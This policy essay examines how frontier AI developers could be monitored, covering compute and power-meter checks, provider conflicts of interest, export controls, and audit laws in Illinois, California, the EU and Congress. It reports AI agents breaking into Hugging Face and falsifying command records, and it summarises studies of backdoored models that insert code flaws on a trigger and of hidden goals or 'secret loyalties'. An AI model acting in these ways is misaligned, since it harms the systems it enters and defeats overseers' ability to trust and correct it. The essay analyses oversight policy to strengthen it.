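Google and Meta train models in their own data centers, so no outside company bills them for computing time. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply when a company uses its own data centers, but the developer would then keep the records on itself, as a grid operator would if it owned all the power plants.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers and eventually inspect those centers. One way to check the reports is to send randomly chosen chips a puzzle with a short deadline. A chip that misses the deadline may be busy with an undeclared run.

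A power meter that the developer doesn't control seems more practical. Kimpson and colleagues found that it needs to take only two readings a second, and a technician can fit one to the cables of an existing building. A 105-megawatt load is also very hard to hide from the local utility. The monitor could at least use the meter to detect that a large run was probably under way, and then ask the developer for its logs.

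### Providers that invest in their customers or compete with them

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, control two-thirds of the cloud market, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025). *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) devotes an appendix to the three companies' conflicts of interest across the AI industry.

Compute providers can have conflicting interests in the developers they would monitor. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, sells it computing power and trains rival models. If Google had to decide whether an Anthropic run broke the rules, it would have financial reasons to be lenient and competitive reasons to be strict. Even a provider with no such ties might hesitate to report a customer that could move a contract worth billions to a competitor. Large power companies can put the same pressure on grid operators.

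FERC's division of labor for power markets would help here. Providers could keep three of the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave them: security, record keeping, and cutting off a customer when a regulator orders it. An outside monitor would do the fourth, verification, using raw records from every provider. The regulator would get the same records directly, as FERC does from grid operators.

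The monitor would still need to check that the records were complete, because a provider could leave out work for its own models or for a favored customer. The monitor could compare the records with chip purchases and power use. If a provider had bought 100,000 chips for a site and the site drew 105 megawatts, the provider would need to explain why its bills covered only 60,000 chips.

### Customers' privacy

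The US Constitution probably allows the government to collect the records this monitor needs most. Lu argues that customers have a weak claim to privacy over figures such as the amount of computing they used, because they have already shared these with the provider. But forcing a provider to decrypt data could be an unconstitutional search, and forcing it to write decryption tools would probably violate its freedom of speech.

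This legal limit is close to the technical one, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption that they cannot undo themselves. The 2024 draft rule risked going beyond the legal limit because it would have required providers to report models based on what the models might be capable of, which nobody can determine from billing records.

Usage figures can still be commercially sensitive. A rival that knew when a developer had started a 69-million-chip-hour run could guess when the developer's next model would be ready. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with codes, but there are so few frontier developers that anyone in the industry could probably tell which one had rented 100,000 chips. The monitor would need confidentiality rules at least as strict as those for power plants' offers.

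Monitoring deployed models would be much more intrusive. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a training run is one long job for one identifiable customer, while a deployed model answers huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Checking those requests would mean reading what users ask. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, people can run it without using any of the big providers.

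### Chips in other countries

A monitor with records from every American provider would still miss computing done elsewhere. If the developer in the example moved a quarter of its computing to a foreign provider outside the scheme, the monitor would count only 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

Foreign customers can also use American chips without the US government noticing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading Chinese procurement documents.

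The United States has some leverage over foreign providers because they want its chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald, export rules did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026, but the Commerce Department could make reporting or a cap on sales a condition of a chip export license. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted international monitoring. He expects the institutions for such monitoring to take years or decades to build.

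Someone would also have to check that exported chips stayed where they were supposed to be. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men fooled inspectors with dummy servers with realistic labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

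### Dangers that don't show up on the meter

A compute monitor could have told investigators how many chip-hours OpenAI's agents used when they broke into Hugging Face, but it could not have detected the break-in from those numbers.

People can also do a lot of harm with a small amount of computing. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not take an exceptional amount. Removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download takes much less computing than training the model did.

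Any fixed limit also gets weaker as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would cover more customers with no connection to frontier AI.

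In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph thinks compute is the best thing to regulate because providers already measure it, though he concedes that "compute is not harm." He proposes tradable permits for large training runs, and developers would need fewer permits if independent evaluations showed they had good safeguards. So even a scheme based on compute would need evaluators to judge the models.

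### What a compute monitor could usefully do

The monitor would be best at checking a number the developer has reported. If a developer declares a run of 10^26 operations in March, the bills and power records should show about 69 million chip-hours, and the monitor can find out within days if they don't.

Monitoring through compute providers could also help check a promise not to train a particular model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for data centers to keep a register of their workloads and show that other work used enough of their chip-hours to leave too few for the prohibited training. A trusted data center could rerun samples of the declared work to confirm that the register is accurate.

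The share of its chip-hours that a developer must account for depends on the length of the period. A developer with 300,000 chips has about 208 million chip-hours in 29 days, and must account for at least two-thirds of them to rule out a hidden run of 69 million chip-hours. Over a full year it has 2.6 billion, and would have to account for more than 97 percent to rule out the same run. An agreement to pause for a month would therefore be much easier to verify than a yearly limit, unless the monitor checked the records month by month.

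An evaluator inside the developer could also use the provider's records to check whether AI agents' logs are complete, by comparing the computing use in the logs with the provider's independent total.

| Task | Would providers' records be enough? |
|---|---|
| Checking the size and dates of a declared training run | Yes |
| Checking a pause or a limit on training | Yes, if they cover nearly all of the developer's chips |
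| Finding an undeclared frontier run | Often, if all providers take part and the monitor knows who their customers are |
| Checking whether agents' logs are complete | Partly, since the evaluator also needs the logs |
| Finding a small run that removes a model's safeguards | No |
| Judging whether a model is deceptive or its internal use is safe | No |

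## Laws and bills that could give an AI monitor authority

No American law yet in force requires AI developers to admit outside evaluators. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and neither state's system will be running before 2028. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, but none has passed. The European Union is further ahead. Its code of practice already calls for external evaluators, and its regulator can fine developers.

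### Illinois: an annual audit by a firm the developer chooses

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

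It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of its models. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An auditor checks once a year whether the company has met these requirements.

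The auditor therefore holds the company to promises that the company wrote. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover but doesn't set a standard for any of them, and no official has to approve the framework. In PJM, by contrast, the grid operator must approve a plant's fuel cost policy before the monitor checks offers against it.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The law doesn't mention interviews or live systems, so an auditor who wanted to question engineers or plant test cases in the monitoring software might have to negotiate for permission.

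The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract, much the same pressure that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. The state does not license auditors or review a developer's decision to replace one.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the developer can still redact it. FERC gets the underlying auction data every day, so it is much better able to check its monitors' work.

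Only the attorney general can sue over these violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law doesn't let anyone order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

Some of its other provisions are stronger. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. This ban seems broad enough to cover answers to an auditor. A similar rule let FERC act against JPMorgan before FERC had resolved the manipulation case. Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

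The whistleblower protection doesn't cover reports to the auditor. It bars a developer from punishing its safety staff for reporting serious dangers or violations to government officials, to managers or to colleagues with authority to investigate. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over the way he had communicated with METR, and an employee in that position could not rely on this part of the law.

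Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but most parts of the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count only if OpenAI's agents had used deception to get around the company's controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents did falsify records of their commands, but a company's lawyers could easily dispute whether the other conditions were met.

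### California vets auditors, and Europe has a regulator

California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", firms with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also work out how to suspend a firm for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

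Developers don't have to hire one of these firms, but those that do can choose the firm and pay it market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The firms must report to the state every year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found at any particular developer. If someone later sues the developer, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

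Illinois will require audits but will not vet the auditors. It could fill that gap by accepting only firms designated by California, which will vet auditors but not require audits. That would help keep out incompetent firms, but developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, and Meta refused, but signing is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which binds companies whether or not they sign. For the most capable models, signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test for the most serious risks. Signatories can skip the external tests if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

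The developer appoints these evaluators and includes their results in a report to the European Commission's AI Office. The code mainly provides for tests around a model's release, so it doesn't create a permanent monitor. Its advantage is that the Commission has been able, since August 2026, to demand information, appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

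### Four federal proposals

The most ambitious American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which exists only as a discussion draft. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The fourth proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress.

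| Proposal | Evaluators | Who acts on findings | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Department | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refuse the approval that a model needs before release |
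| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Block a model that poses an imminent risk of mass harm |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would choose the evaluators, who would be its own staff. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Hashim and colleagues do not report who would choose or pay the private organizations under the other two bills.

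The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. This is an advantage over a license required only for release, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, could also require "meaningful human oversight" and limit the pace of development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

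The drawback is that although the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it was signed. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Next Web reported that the government would also have to convince a court.

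Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If the assessment lasted eleven weeks, as METR's at Anthropic did, an evaluator who found the risk in the first week could wait ten more weeks to report it and still meet the deadline.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is plausible, because the government has already found an informal way to stop one. Thomas (2026) describes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* how the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable Fable 5 after its release. The government lifted the restriction after negotiations. This power is fast but unpredictable, so a company has a fair case for wanting a written test. However, the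 test in Anthropic's draft is very hard to meet.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's software failed to monitor 5 percent of its AI agents' work. Under Anthropic's draft, the gap would probably not count as urgent, because nobody could show that a catastrophe was imminent. In Illinois, it would appear in the annual audit if the developer had promised fuller coverage. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could respond before anything went wrong if it had already written a monitoring standard. A power market monitor can refer a suspected violation to FERC without having to predict a disaster.

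None of the three congressional proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act. Its July version aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of that version, has not formally joined the new one.

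The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats are about to take control, and Maria Cantwell, their senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, but a later administration could drop that demand without asking Congress.

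### A government agency

Government evaluators don't need a developer's goodwill to keep their jobs, and there are few enough developers for government evaluation to be practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch.

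It also warns that a requirement for approval before release is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. Hiring is a serious obstacle. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants be paid that much.

The other objection is that the government is a customer. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman worry about "secret loyalties", where a developer trains a model to advance someone's interests without telling users. Federal agencies have bought ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for their staff, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. The executive branch also controls export licenses for chips and can bring antitrust cases.

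Executive branch officials have good reason to look for a model that secretly favors its developer or a foreign government, but much less reason to look for one that favors the president. A developer hoping for a contract or a quick approval might build such a model without being asked, guessing that it would please them. FERC has no comparable conflict of interest because it isn't a major customer in the power auctions it oversees.

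The three writers show that this would be hard to detect, though not that any administration has done it. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. In another, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed.

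Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team, perhaps by reviving its former Office of Technology Assessment. They suggest that, until then, independent researchers test the commercial models officials use. The second experiment suggests that these tests would miss a well-hidden loyalty, because outsiders usually can't see the training data.

A congressional team with full access would have a better chance. It could report publicly but could not enforce the law, because the Constitution leaves enforcement to the executive. It would be in a similar position to a market monitor whose regulator was under suspicion, so it would be more useful as a second evaluator than as a replacement for the first.

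### Licensed private firms

Private evaluators can pay market salaries and start work sooner. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes".

Competition among verifiers could reward the most lenient firm, because a developer that has to buy an audit may prefer an easy one. Real-world outcomes would not correct this quickly, because catastrophes are rare. If a lax verifier's clients had a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year, there would be about an 82 percent chance of no disaster in ten years.

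The regulator could instead check the verifiers' work by repeating a random sample of their tests, like the back-checks in Gujarat. It could also choose the verifier, as Texas does for its power market. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that to check the verifiers, a regulator would have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating their work. Repeating only a sample would limit this duplication.

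Private firms also need someone to define what counts as a failure. In a letter to the Senate in September, a coalition that included ARI (2026) argued that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent. Without such standards, as in the revised FRONTIER Act, a verifier could have no broken rule to cite, like PJM's monitor in its complaint about data centers.

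### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Brokers must join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. By July 2026, Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had called for a similar organization for AI, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one.

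Thomas's proposal is more detailed than most. Staff of the monitoring body would audit developers throughout the life of a model, and models would have to pass safety tests even for internal use. The body could impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while a government supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions. A charge on compute providers would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. PJM's customers fund their monitor through a separate charge for much the same reason.

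The main attraction is that people who understand the technology would help write the rules and could update them quickly. Each company would also know that its rivals faced the same costs. Congress would have to pass an antitrust exception, because competitors normally can't legally agree to slow down together.

FERC already supervises a body like this, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid. FERC can order it to propose a standard on a particular problem but, according to Thomas, cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. In that case, Thomas would let the AI supervisor write the rule itself.

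The obvious risk is capture by the industry, since an AI body might have a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical broker. Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board, as at FINRA, where they outnumber industry governors 12 to 10. But a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, so on a board of FINRA's size, five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate whom all the independents wanted. Thomas intends this rule to produce governors whom the industry respects, but the industry could also use it to keep out candidates it fears.

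FINRA's history gives some support to both sides. In 1994 economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. They discovered this in trading data, not through the industry's own regulator. The SEC later required more public representation on the regulator's board. Thomas presents such reforms as a reason to trust a model that has been corrected over decades. The pricing episode is also a reason to give raw data to people outside the industry body.

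A supervised industry body could write the rules and leave the monitoring to someone else. Similarly, companies that trade in power markets help shape the rules but don't choose or supervise the monitor.

### Entering without permission

The Constitution restricts searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. The warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency only has to show that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan, not that it suspects a violation.

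A few closely regulated industries are an exception. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It said other businesses must normally be able to contest a demand for records before a neutral decision-maker. AI developers don't have a long history of close regulation, so a court might well refuse to add them.

This would complicate, but not necessarily defeat, a plan to let government evaluators look at anything at any time. Congress could let developers contest a demand before a judge within a day or two and require them to preserve the records in the meantime. It could also make access a condition of a license, as it is for nuclear plants, although courts limit the conditions a government may attach. Using private evaluators would not necessarily avoid the problem, because in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives'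 Association* (1989) the Court applied the same constitutional protection to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

### Trade secrets

A developer may argue that its training methods are property and that the government would have to pay for taking them. The Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the law had promised secrecy when the company submitted it, but not if the company knew the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway to get its product approved.

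Publishing secrets therefore carries more legal risk than letting a monitor see them. A law could reduce that risk by stating from the start what the monitor may publish and who settles disputes over redactions, while still giving the regulator the full report. Illinois's decision to let developers redact the state's copy goes further than is needed to protect trade secrets, since FERC has received confidential data from power markets for years.

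### Giving public power to a private body

Courts also limit how far Congress can hand government power to private organizations. Thomas explains that an industry body's rules can't take effect without government approval, and that some courts have suggested the government must also be able to edit them. Enforcement raises the same issue. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

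Market monitors largely avoid this problem because they can't punish anyone. That limit makes it legally easier to give a private firm the job, but it also let PJM's board ignore its monitor's advice about the December auction.

An AI law that used private verifiers would need a similar division. If a verifier's failing grade automatically banned a model, the developer could argue that a private company was exercising public power. The law would be easier to defend if the regulator approved the test beforehand, could itself suspend the model as soon as it received the result, and had to hear the developer's appeal quickly.
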